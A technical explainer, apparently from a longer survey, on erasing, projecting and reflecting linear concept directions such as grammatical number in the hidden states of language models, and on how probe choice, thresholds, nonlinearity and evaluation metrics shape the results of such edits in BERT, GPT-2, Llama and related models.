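Suppose the later network uses the probe's own logit, so u = w and c = −5. The margin starts at 20 and falls by 5 for each unit moved. It reaches zero after 4 units, so t* is 1 and the two verbs are equally likely. The same is true of every other projected state, singular or plural. Moving the state 2% farther, as DeepFool does, lowers the probability of "are" only to 40%.

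Now let the network use the same direction with a different threshold, c = −7. The margin starts at 18 and falls to −2 at the probe's boundary, so t* is 18/20 = 0.9, and at the boundary the network gives "is" a probability of about 88%. The edit reverses the prediction for this state, but every projected state ends up with the same margin, slightly on the singular side, and therefore the same prediction. The singular state (0, −1), for example, starts with a margin of −11 and has a t* of 1.22, so its prediction stays "is".

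The network may also use a different direction, such as u = (5, 0) with c = 0. The margin then starts at 15, and moving to the boundary removes 12. The remaining margin of 3 gives "are" a probability of about 95%, and t* is 1.25. Such mismatches do occur. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can separate a network's inputs without steering its output.

Finally, the network may use the probe's logit along with other evidence. In "The authors that admire the teacher ___ happy", the verb "admire" also shows that the subject is plural. Suppose this adds 6 to the margin, for a total of 26. Boundary projection removes 20, so "are" keeps a probability of 99.8% and t* is 1.3. Hao and Linzen found that in sentences with such a verb, editing only the subject's state did not affect BERT's accuracy.

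| What the margin depends on | Original margin | Margin on the boundary | Probability of "are" on the boundary | t* | Margin at the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's logit | 20 | 0 | 50% | 1 | −20 |
| The probe's direction, shifted threshold | 18 | −2 | 12% | 0.9 | −22 |
| Another direction | 15 | 3 | 95% | 1.25 | −9 |
| The probe's logit and other evidence | 26 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.3 | −14 |

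All four networks predict "is" at the mirror image, where t is 2. Moving the state well past the boundary is therefore a more reliable way to get the opposite verb than stopping near it, where a modest mismatch between probe and network can preserve the original answer.

The probability of "are" can change abruptly as t increases. If the margin equals the probe's logit, the probability for the state (3, 4) stays above 99% until t reaches 0.77 and is below 1% after t = 1.23. For (2, 1), whose logit is only 5, the same change is spread from t = 0.08 to t = 1.92. An experimenter who tests (3, 4) only at t = 0.5 might conclude that the network does not use the probe's direction.

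### Three results that people call "chance"

Researchers often summarise an edit by the accuracy after it. On a test set with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, 50% accuracy can arise in three ways.

Predictions can be near chance because every sentence is a near tie, with the probabilities of "is" and "are" both close to 50%. This happens when the network uses the probe's own logit to choose between them. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because it scores a prediction as right or wrong even when its probability is only 50.1%. If all the probabilities lie between 49% and 51%, accuracy can still be 50%, 90% or 10%, depending on tiny remaining differences, even rounding errors.

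Alternatively, the network's answer may depend on weak leftover evidence that has no useful relation to the subject's number. Once the main evidence is gone, the network might match the verb to the noun nearest the gap, or favor "are" after certain words. It would then give "is" for some sentences and "are" for others, and be right about half the time.

Accuracy is also 50% when the network predicts the same verb every time. The network with the shifted threshold predicts "is" for every projected state, so it gets all the singular subjects right and all the plural ones wrong. Nullspace projection also makes a network that uses the probe's own logit predict the same verb every time, because it leaves every state with a logit of −5.

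| | Probability of "are" | Accuracy on singular and plural subjects | Share of "are" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | Close to 50% on every sentence | Not informative | Not informative |
| Leftover evidence decides | Above 50% on some sentences, below on others | About 50% on each | About half, if neither verb has an advantage |
| One verb always wins | On the same side of 50% throughout | 100% on one, 0% on the other | 0% or 100% |

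An experimenter therefore needs at least the accuracy for each class and a histogram of the margins. The average log loss is less useful because different sets of margins can give the same value. It is 0.69 when every margin is 0, but 1.13 both when every margin is −2 and when half the margins in each class are −2 and half are 2.

The area under the ROC curve is also worth checking, because it measures whether plural subjects still tend to have higher margins than singular ones. Suppose that after an edit every singular subject has a margin of −3 and every plural subject a margin of −1. The network always chooses "is", so its accuracy is 50%, but the area under the curve is 1 because the edit has shifted the answers without erasing the subject's number.

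### Why deleting a direction does not reverse the answers

To give the opposite verb a higher probability in every sentence, the network has to predict "are" for singular subjects and "is" for plural ones. It can do this only if the edited states still differ between singular and plural subjects.

The states (3, 4) and (−1.8, −2.4) are mirror images across the boundary, with probe logits of 20 and −20. Boundary projection sends both to (0.6, 0.8). If the rest of the sentence is also the same, the later layers give the same answer for both, which is right for one subject and wrong for the other. Reflection instead swaps the two states. It keeps all the information about grammatical number but reverses its meaning, and a second reflection would restore the original states.

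The same argument applies to whole datasets. After boundary projection, w·h has the same value for every state, so a network that uses only this quantity gives every subject the same margin. More generally, suppose that nothing the later layers receive depends on the subject's number. Let q be the share of singular subjects for which the network answers "is". The share must be the same for plural subjects, so with balanced classes the accuracy is

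½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½.

The result is 50% whatever the later layers compute.

But boundary projection makes the states equal only along w. In the dataset used earlier, the singular states average (0, −2) and the plural ones (6, 0), and these averages are still 3.6 apart after projection. A network that uses the first coordinate, with u = (5, 0) and c = −15, gives the two averages margins of −15 and 15 before the edit and −7.2 and 7.2 after it, so it still gets both right.

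The remaining difference can reverse the answers. Let u = (1, 2) and c = −1. The margins for the two averages are −5 and 5 before the edit but 0.72 and −0.72 after it, so both end up on the wrong side. If the states in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, accuracy falls from 97% to about 27%. The projected states vary only along (4, −3), where plural subjects have the higher values. High values along (4, −3) push this network toward "is", although before the edit the effect of w outweighed this. Accuracy can therefore fall well below 50% after boundary projection because of a direction that the edit left unchanged. LEACE makes the averages equal, so it would give 50% on the same Gaussian data.

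*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines what a later classifier can recover from erased states. If no predictor of any kind can find the concept in the states, the data-processing inequality of information theory implies that the classifier's output cannot reveal it either. This guarantee doesn't automatically hold when only linear predictors fail. Ravfogel et al. prove a version of it for a classifier with two answers, with the simplifying assumption that each predictor can output only two different probabilities.

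A classifier with more than two possible answers can sometimes recover grammatical number when a linear probe cannot. Suppose singular states cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and plural states around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a classifier with four answers can identify the quadrant, and therefore whether the state is singular or plural. BERT's later layers could do something similar, so even LEACE cannot guarantee an accuracy of exactly 50%.

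### Unequal classes and more than two answers

If the classes are not balanced, chance need not be 50%. With π for the share of singular subjects, the accuracy of a network without any information about number is

π·q + (1 − π)·(1 − q).

This accuracy lies between π and 1 − π. In the test data that Canby and colleagues used, 69.8% of the subjects are singular, so a network that always predicts "is" would score 69.8%, and one that always predicts "are" would score 30.2%. Without separate figures for the two classes, a score of 69.8% might look like partial erasure and 30.2% like partial reversal.

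Base rates also affect where the tie should be. If 70% of subjects are singular, a well-calibrated network with no evidence about a subject's number should have a margin of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. A probe trained on balanced classes doesn't account for this preference, so the network may still prefer "is" on the probe's boundary, where the evidence for singular and plural is equal. A probe trained on the natural mixture has its boundary where the evidence for plural is just strong enough to offset the lower base rate.

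Canby and colleagues deliberately ignore the base rates when they ask for equal probabilities after a removal. They reason that neither the frozen network nor the independent probe was trained on edited states, so neither could learn to fall back on the base rates. But a frozen network or probe need not output equal probabilities, as the shifted threshold shows. For a concept with two values, they score how complete a removal is as 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the independent probe's probability of "plural". If that probe gave every edited state a probability of 12%, it could no longer tell singular from plural, yet the score would be only 0.24.

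With three equally common answers, such as first, second and third person, chance is 33%. Moving a state to the boundary between two of the classes does not bring predictions to chance, because it equalizes only those two probabilities. If the scores there are 2, 2 and −3, the probabilities are 49.8%, 49.8% and 0.3%, which still nearly rules out the third answer. Making all three equally likely requires meeting two conditions at once, which the joint projection for several probes can do.

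### When the margin is not linear

BERT's later layers are nonlinear, so u can change as the state moves. For example, the margin might level off on both sides of the boundary, as in m = 10·tanh(z/4), where z is the probe's logit and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The state (3, 4) then has a margin of almost 10, and small moves hardly change it. Estimating u from the gradient at this state gives a t* of about 1,100, but the true value is 1.

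Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such plateaus in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the states of two prompts after the first layer, moved from one state to the other in small steps, and ran the remaining layers at each step. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the scores of the two preferred next words changed similarly. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and somewhat smoother when they edited the state at the seventh layer.

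For very similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear. A change of subject number could follow either pattern, since the two sentences are almost identical but require different verbs. Janiak and colleagues also moved the whole state towards another natural state, whereas boundary projection changes it only along w.

If the jump is sharp, true ties should be rare. For example, a network with m = 10·tanh(z − 2) has the same t* of 0.9 for (3, 4) as the linear network with the shifted threshold. On the probe's boundary, the linear network gives "is" a probability of 88%, but this one gives it more than 99.9%. An accuracy near 50% would then more likely mean that the network always favors one verb, or that leftover evidence determines its choice, than that it gives both verbs about equal probability.

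Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider the extreme case where part of a state affects the output only through its sign. If BERT used the probe's logit this way, it would predict opposite verbs with full confidence at t = 0.98 and t = 1.02.

The effects of large steps can depart from the linear formula too. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases, but the probability of a single word can rise and then fall. For some layers and strengths, a punctuation mark becomes the most likely next token. Transformers also normalise each state before using it, which limits the effect of even a very large step. The formula may therefore give a t* of 5 for a state whose answer never changes.

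For these reasons, measuring t* is safer than calculating it from a gradient. An experimenter can run the later layers at values of t from, say, 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and record where the margin crosses zero for each sentence. This takes 31 partial forward passes per sentence, which is little compute for a model the size of BERT.

### Whether states on the boundary are unusual inputs

The boundary often runs between two clusters, where natural states may be rare. The later layers might then respond to how unusual the edited state is rather than to its lack of grammatical number. Canby and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their independent probes, which rarely gave equal probabilities after number was removed and were trained without natural examples of states that lack it.

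Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that shows how this can happen. It has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it assigns a state to class A if its score, the sum of the outputs, is above zero. Two natural class A states score 0.25 and 0.5, but the point halfway between them scores 0, so the circuit does not assign it to class A. When Grant and colleagues moved a class B state by the difference between the class averages, it scored 0.5 and was assigned to class A as expected, but only through a unit that none of the natural states activate.

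They also found that three common ways of editing real networks move states away from their natural distribution. They stress that this is not always harmful, since the directions in which the edited states are unusual may not affect later layers.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often edits that change a model's answer depend on unusual activity. They restricted each later neuron to the range of values it takes in ordinary sentences with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful edits depended on activity outside these ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on subject-verb agreement for one kind of edit, in which a search had to find a working direction while avoiding those that carry the genuine signal.

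This suggests that unusual activity rarely explains successful edits, at least in the older models. But the test can miss unnatural combinations of values that are each within the normal range. Liu and Chen also counted an edit as successful only if the margin changed sign, so the result provides little evidence about states that stop on the boundary.

Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones also doesn't show whether the edit removed information about number or caused general damage. Liu and Chen planted mechanisms in the models, which only edited states could activate. In a test with "he" and "she", the successful edits that relied on these mechanisms tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful edits. A more direct check for boundary projection is to compare the combined probability of "is" and "are" before and after the edit. If it falls from 90% to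 2%, equal probabilities for the two verbs probably reflect general damage rather than missing information about number.

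## What experiments show about erasing and flipping a concept

If the downstream margin is linear, its value after erasure (t = 1) is halfway between the original margin and the margin at the mirror image (t = 2). For example, erasure leaves a margin of 0 if flipping takes it from 10 to −10, but 4 if flipping takes it from 10 to −2. A successful flip therefore doesn't show what erasure would do. Experimenters have to measure both, and most studies measured only one.

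The early experiments, from 2020 to 2024, used BERT. They are now dated, but later work still relies on their methods and controls. Experiments from 2026 cover models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Flipping the subject's number in BERT

Hao and Linzen reported a much larger effect than earlier studies had. Their test sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the verb. Editing every position at layer 8 along eight INLP directions, with a step factor of 5, reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. They got similar results with 25 more BERT models trained from different random starting points. For most sentences, the answer therefore changed at some value of t between 0 and 5, but these accuracy figures don't identify the value.

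Editing only the subject's state at the same layer lowered accuracy to 57.5%. This figure probably averages over two kinds of sentence, though it is close enough to 50% to look like erasure. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" shows that the subject is singular. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows it too. On the first kind, editing the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. On the second kind, neither that edit nor editing the subject and the embedded verb together had any effect. A test set with both kinds can therefore give an accuracy near 50% even if the singular and plural verb forms are not nearly tied in any sentence.

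A rough calculation suggests that second cues do not fully explain the accuracy of 57.5% at layer 8. If sentences with a second cue kept the original accuracy of 91.7% and all the others fell to zero, about 63% of the sentences would need a second cue to produce that figure. The test sentences come from Ravfogel and colleagues, who used five kinds of relative clause in equal numbers. Only two of the five contain a second cue, a verb that agrees with the subject: subject relatives ("that admires the teachers") and full passives ("that was admired by the teachers"). If Hao and Linzen kept these proportions, 40% of the sentences would have a second cue and the accuracy would be about 37%. By layer 8, the edit had probably also begun to fail on some sentences without a second cue, perhaps because information about number had already spread from the subject to other positions.

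None of these figures measures what happens on the boundary. Hao and Linzen interpret α = 1 in their notation as erasure, but they tested α = 2, 3 and 5. They used α = 1 only while fitting the directions, when they removed each direction before training the next probe, and they did not report BERT's verb predictions for those states. Their rule that accuracy near 50% indicates erasure is therefore an interpretation, and the 57.5% result shows how it could mislead. Even with α = 1, the states would have reached the probes' decision boundaries only if the probes had zero bias.

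The effect of an edit also depends on which position's hidden states the probes were trained on. When Hao and Linzen trained probes on the subjects' states, edits along the probes' directions in layers 10 to 12 had no effect on accuracy, even when they edited every position. When they instead trained the probes on states at the verb's position and edited that position at layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. The first result alone might have suggested that BERT's last layers don't use a linear encoding of number.

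### A smaller effect for relative clauses

In the AlterRep experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues changed a different concept, whether BERT represents the blank as inside or outside the relative clause. They used sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the two nouns differ in number. Before any edit, BERT gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 95% of these sentences, and the wrong verb averaged 8% of their combined probability.

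Encoding the gap as inside the clause raised that error probability by at most 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. BERT was already right about most sentences, so there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences it originally got wrong, the error probability fell by up to 16 points, and BERT's preference changed to the right verb in up to 30% of cases.

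At α = 4, the edit should put every state well onto the "inside" side of all eight classifiers, but the wrong verb's average probability was only about 22%. Hao and Linzen take such small effects as a sign that the linear encoding is a minor part of how the network represents the feature.

That may be true of relative clauses, but the two studies differ in other ways. Reversing the subject's number changes the fact that determines the verb, whereas moving the gap into the relative clause changes only which noun should determine it. Ravfogel and colleagues also edited a single position, and Hao and Linzen's results show how much weaker a single-position edit can be. We therefore can't attribute the difference between 14 points and 76 points to the concept's encoding alone.

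Linear classifiers could tell whether a word was inside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the word embeddings, but edits changed the verb in the predicted way only in the middle layers of BERT-base (5 to 8). In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the effective edits were in layers 12 to 17. Edits along directions fitted to one kind of relative clause also affected sentences with other kinds, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent relative clause boundaries partly in a way shared across constructions and partly in a way specific to each.

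Sentences where the boundary shouldn't matter served as a check. When both nouns had the same number or there was no relative clause, the edit at α = 4 made no significant difference. Only the larger values of α disturbed these sentences.

### Comparing with random directions

As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their edits with ten random eight-dimensional subspaces. The error probability changed very little, and the changes did not follow the predicted pattern. Random edits had larger effects in smaller networks. Eight directions are about 1% of the 768 dimensions in BERT-base but 6% of the 128 in BERT-tiny, a two-layer version. In BERT-tiny, the original edits did not produce the predicted pattern more clearly than the random edits at any layer.

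Hao and Linzen tested whether the number directions encode anything besides number. They edited the states of all words other than nouns and verbs, then measured how well BERT predicted those words. Edits along the number directions did not increase perplexity, but edits along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average.

This effect is far larger than the very small changes Ravfogel and colleagues found. At least some of the difference comes from the measures used, since the error probability compares only two verbs, while perplexity reflects damage to predictions across the whole vocabulary.

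The comparison may also make the number directions look better than they are. The edit multiplies a state's existing component along a direction, and a word such as "near" may have almost no component along a direction that separates singular subjects from plural ones, in which case its state would barely move. A fairer control would make the random edits the same length as the real ones.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

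These studies judge an edit by the verb that BERT predicts afterwards. If the verb doesn't change, either BERT doesn't use the concept or the edit didn't change the concept properly. Canby and colleagues try to separate these explanations by scoring the edited state with probes that weren't used to design the edit.

Completeness measures how close the independent probe's output is to the output the edit should produce. For a flip of grammatical number, it is the probability the probe gives the new number. For a removal, it is 1 if the probe gives singular and plural 50% each, and 0 if it gives either one 100%.

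The probe's output should match the grammatical number that BERT's state encodes, even when BERT has the subject's number wrong. Once number is removed from the state, the probe should therefore assign equal probability to singular and plural.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another property, in this case the number of a noun that stands between the subject and the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". If the probe for this noun gives "plural" a probability of p before the edit and p′ after it, then

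selectivity = 1 − |p′ − p| / max(p, 1 − p).

A change from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, gives a selectivity of 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the average completeness C and the average selectivity S,

R = 2CS / (C + S).

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness as a flip is near zero, so its reliability is too.

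Canby and colleagues applied this to over a million Wikipedia sentences, split into three parts for designing the edits, training the independent probes and testing. They edited BERT's state at the gap. Besides INLP, R-LACE and AlterRep, they tested three gradient-based methods. These train a small neural network as the probe, then change each of the state's 768 numbers by at most a fixed amount to make the network predict the opposite value. The table gives each method's last-layer scores at the strength where it was most reliable.

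| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (gradient-based) | Flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (gradient-based) | Flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient-based) | Flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

(In discussing the results, Canby and colleagues give INLP's completeness as 0.35, but only the 0.33 from their table is consistent with its reliability.)

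The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in BERT's layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. INLP and R-LACE came last in nearly all layers. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number more linearly near its output because the final layer has to make the answer linearly separable. Finding linear concepts in a network's last layer may therefore be weak evidence about its middle layers.

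AlterRep's high scores coincided with a nearly complete reversal of BERT's answers. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of the test sentences, and at most strengths AlterRep reduced this almost to zero. The gradient-based methods could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond those where they were most reliable, and selectivity was much lower there. With INLP and R-LACE, the relation between reliability and accuracy was less clear.

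### Whether removal is really less reliable

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers in this experiment, but INLP's completeness is 0.33 and AlterRep's is 1.00. Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that natural sentences always have grammatical number, so the independent probes never saw hidden states without it in training.

However, the scoring probably accounts for some of the gap. To score 0.9, a flipped state needs a probe logit of at least 2.2 in the new direction, with no upper limit, while a state with number removed needs a logit between −0.2 and 0.2. An edit that slightly misses its target can therefore get a near-perfect score as a flip and a poor one as a removal. AlterRep and INLP could score very differently even if their directions were equally accurate.

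A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe's probabilities were on average 0.33 away from 0.5, for example at 0.83 or 0.17. This score is possible even if the probe gives every state the same probability and so can no longer tell singular from plural.

The scores also depend on the choice of independent probe. Those in the table come from small neural networks, which can detect nonlinear information that INLP and R-LACE are not designed to remove. With linear probes, both methods had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the ranking of the methods in each layer stayed much the same. Selectivity also covers only one other property, and about 83% of the sentences lack the second noun needed to measure it.

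### What happens to the answer after removal

A probe's output is only indirect evidence about the network's own predictions. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing deletes a concept with INLP and measures how well the network still predicts words. BERT still identified most words after losing coarse part-of-speech tags. Chance accuracy on this task is practically zero because the vocabulary has about 30,000 words. Choosing between two verbs has a much clearer chance level of 50%.

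Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compared removal and reflection along the same axis in six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The 1,200 prompts, half with singular subjects, stop just before the verb. Each contains a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". The margin between plural and singular verbs is the sum of the logits for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was".

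Schiffman computes the axis from the states and the gradients of this margin, without a trained probe. Let the rows of H be the states with their mean subtracted, and let the rows of J be the margin's gradients at those states. The singular value decomposition of HJᵀ finds the directions along which the states both vary and affect the margin. The axis is Hᵀu₁, where u₁ is the first left singular vector. A single direction dominated in every model. It was nearly parallel to the difference between the average singular and plural states, with a cosine of 0.92, so Mean Projection would have deleted almost the same direction.

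With q for the axis, scaled to length 1, and μ for the mean state, the two edits are

removal: h − [(h − μ)·q] q

reflection: h − 2[(h − μ)·q] q.

The removal and the flip use step factors of 1 and 2, measured from the plane through the mean state. With equal numbers of singular and plural prompts, this plane passes midway between the two class averages, so the removal is closer to boundary projection than any other edit in this section. A third edit keeps only the component along the axis and replaces everything else with its average.

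The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. Each is the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt has a higher margin than a randomly chosen singular one. A score of 1 means every plural prompt has a higher margin than every singular one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is completely reversed.

| Model | Unedited | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
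| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Reflection reversed the models' preferences almost completely. Removal took them past chance and most of the way to reversal, so the models tended to favour plural verbs more strongly after a singular subject than after a plural one.

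The second noun is the likely cause. Once the subject's number is gone from the state, the word "cabinets" may still push the model towards "are", which is the wrong verb in every such prompt. The "axis only" column supports this explanation. Averaging out everything except the axis improved agreement over the unedited models, so the rest of the state had apparently been favouring the wrong verb. If this is right, removal should give a score near 0.5 on prompts where the two nouns' numbers are unrelated.

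For "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Their combined probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the edit did more than damage the state. The log-odds of "are" against "is" rose from about −2.1 to 4.3. If the log-odds change linearly as the state moves, they are about 1.1 after removal, which gives "are" roughly three quarters of the combined probability. "Are" would then overtake "is" at t* ≈ 0.66, before the state reaches the plane.

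Linearity is a reasonable assumption for these edits because Schiffman made them late in each network, at the layer where reflection had the largest effect. In GPT-2 Large, this was the final normalised state, and the logits are a linear function of it. These late edits provide little evidence about how earlier layers compute which noun is the subject.

Schiffman also edited states while the models generated text freely. At each token where one of the four verbs was likely, the method measured the margin, made a small trial edit to see how fast the margin changed, and then chose an edit just strong enough to reverse it. This estimates t* at each such token from the model's own output, much as DeepFool finds the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. With these edits, GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal", and Llama-3.1 wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made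 great strides". The verb in the second error was not used to find the axis, so the axis seems to encode number in general rather than a preference among four words.

### When zero means singular

Removing a concept can produce a definite answer even when the sentence has no misleading second noun. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction and a strength that is never negative. Removing the "plural" features from the state of a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. Editing the "singular" features in the same way had less effect.

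Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In a network like this, deleting a direction can amount to a flip. Suppose plural subjects have a component of 2 along the plural feature and singular subjects have none. A probe would put its boundary at 1. Deleting the component moves plural states from 2 to 0, which is a step factor of 2, and leaves singular states at 0. The network then predicts singular verbs for every subject, so its accuracy on balanced data is 50%. Moving each state to 1 instead might produce a near tie between singular and plural verbs, but it would raise the singular states to a value that neither class normally has.

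This also weakens the argument that a state without number is necessarily unnatural. If singular is the default, later layers process a noun with no plural mark as an ordinary singular noun. The independent probes should then confidently classify it as singular, and a clean removal would count as a failure under the completeness score.

### When a flip works and removal does not

Schiffman found the opposite pattern in a task with names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John appears twice and answer "Mary". Reflecting 7 to 21 dimensions of the state at the last token reversed the answer almost completely in all six models, with scores near 0. Removing the same dimensions left most of the behaviour intact, with scores between 0.80 and 1.

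The margin keeps its sign after removal but not after reflection, probably because evidence elsewhere supports the same name. An experimenter who tried only removal might conclude that the model doesn't use these dimensions. In the agreement task, the remaining evidence favored the wrong verb, so removal changed the model's preference.

Schiffman then found a second source of the information at the repeated name, in an earlier layer. Reflecting the state at either position alone reversed the answer. Removing the relevant dimensions at only one position usually left performance well above chance, but removing them at both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69 on new names and sentence patterns. The score was no higher than 0.55 on the prompts used to choose the number of dimensions, but only because Schiffman kept adding dimensions until it fell that far.

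Erasing the information took more dimensions than reversing the answer. Across the two positions, keeping only 6 to 51 dimensions, depending on the model, was enough to preserve the behaviour, and reflecting those dimensions reversed it. Bringing performance close to chance required removing 16 to 143 dimensions. Removal takes more dimensions because it has to eliminate nearly all of the evidence, whereas reflection only has to outweigh what remains.

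## When the probe's boundary is not the one the model uses

Schiffman used gradients of the model's output to choose which directions to edit. Probe training, by contrast, uses only hidden states and labels, so nothing in training favours directions that the later layers respond to. If w is nearly perpendicular to u, the direction that determines the downstream margin, boundary projection makes the probe's output neutral between singular and plural, but BERT still predicts the same verb. A probe can predict grammatical number well and still miss the direction the network uses, because a good fit can give its largest weights to directions that contribute almost nothing to its predictions.

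### How a quiet direction dominates a probe

Emneby and colleagues derive these weights for regression probes, which predict a quantity such as a year of birth. They describe each state by its coordinates along the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. After subtracting the means from the states and the targets, the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of state j along one component, fⱼ its target value and a the probe's weight on that component. The best a minimises

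Σⱼ (a·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λa².

The last term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives a·(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ, and dividing by the number of states n gives

a = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where σ² is the variance of the coordinate and cov is its covariance with the target.

Even a direction with no real relation to the target will have some covariance with it in a sample of n states, typically of size σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, dividing this covariance by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the weight is at most about σσ_f√n/λ, which shrinks to zero along with σ.

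Suppose there are 10,000 states and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses only a "loud" direction, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target. A "quiet" direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.0001 with the target. The table shows what happens to a state at (2, 0) after the smallest edit that brings the probe's score to zero.

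| | λ = 0 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the loud direction | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Weight on the quiet direction | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Angle between the probe and the loud direction | 76° | 2.3° |
| Length of the edit | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| Loud coordinate after the edit | 1.88 | 0.003 |
| Step factor t* at which the network's margin reaches zero | 17 | 1.002 |

The quiet direction hardly affects the unpenalised probe's predictions, since a weight of 1 times a standard deviation of 0.01 is only 0.01, against 0.5 for the loud direction. But it accounts for most of the edit, because the smallest change that moves the hidden state to the probe's boundary is mainly a push along the quiet coordinate, here by 47 of its standard deviations. The coordinate the network itself uses falls by only 6%. A short distance to the decision boundary can therefore be a warning sign. If the later layers are even slightly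 sensitive to the quiet direction, a push of 47 standard deviations might also change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept.

The formula also applies to a two-valued concept such as grammatical number if we fit the class labels by least squares. Each component's covariance with the label is then proportional to the same component of δ, the difference between the class averages. As λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less and the probe turns towards δ. A component with high variance but no covariance with the label gets no weight, so the penalty doesn't simply favour high-variance directions.

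### Birth years and a toy transformer

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. They probed the 4,096-dimensional state at the end of the name in layer 8. To test a direction, they replaced a state's component along it with the component from another person's state, then checked whether the predicted decade moved to the other person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared error between the predicted decade and the other person's, with errors measured in decades. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent on the outcomes of these replacements.

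| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe predicted birth years best, but editing along its direction gave the same intervention loss as no edit. The other two directions roughly halved the loss but still left a typical error of about 25 years.

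States vary so little along the unregularised direction that the swaps may have been too small to show an effect. To test this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the space spanned by the 100 components with the largest weights in the unregularised probe, and found no direction with an appreciable effect. The ridge probe gave little weight to the top component, whose variance is about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so it wasn't just following variance either.

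Ordinary cross-validation would have caught the problem in Llama. The unregularised probe, fitted to 80% of the prompts, had a loss of 0.05 on those and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But cross-validation wouldn't have helped in the other test, which used a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The probes in that test predicted the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The dataset contained every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error.

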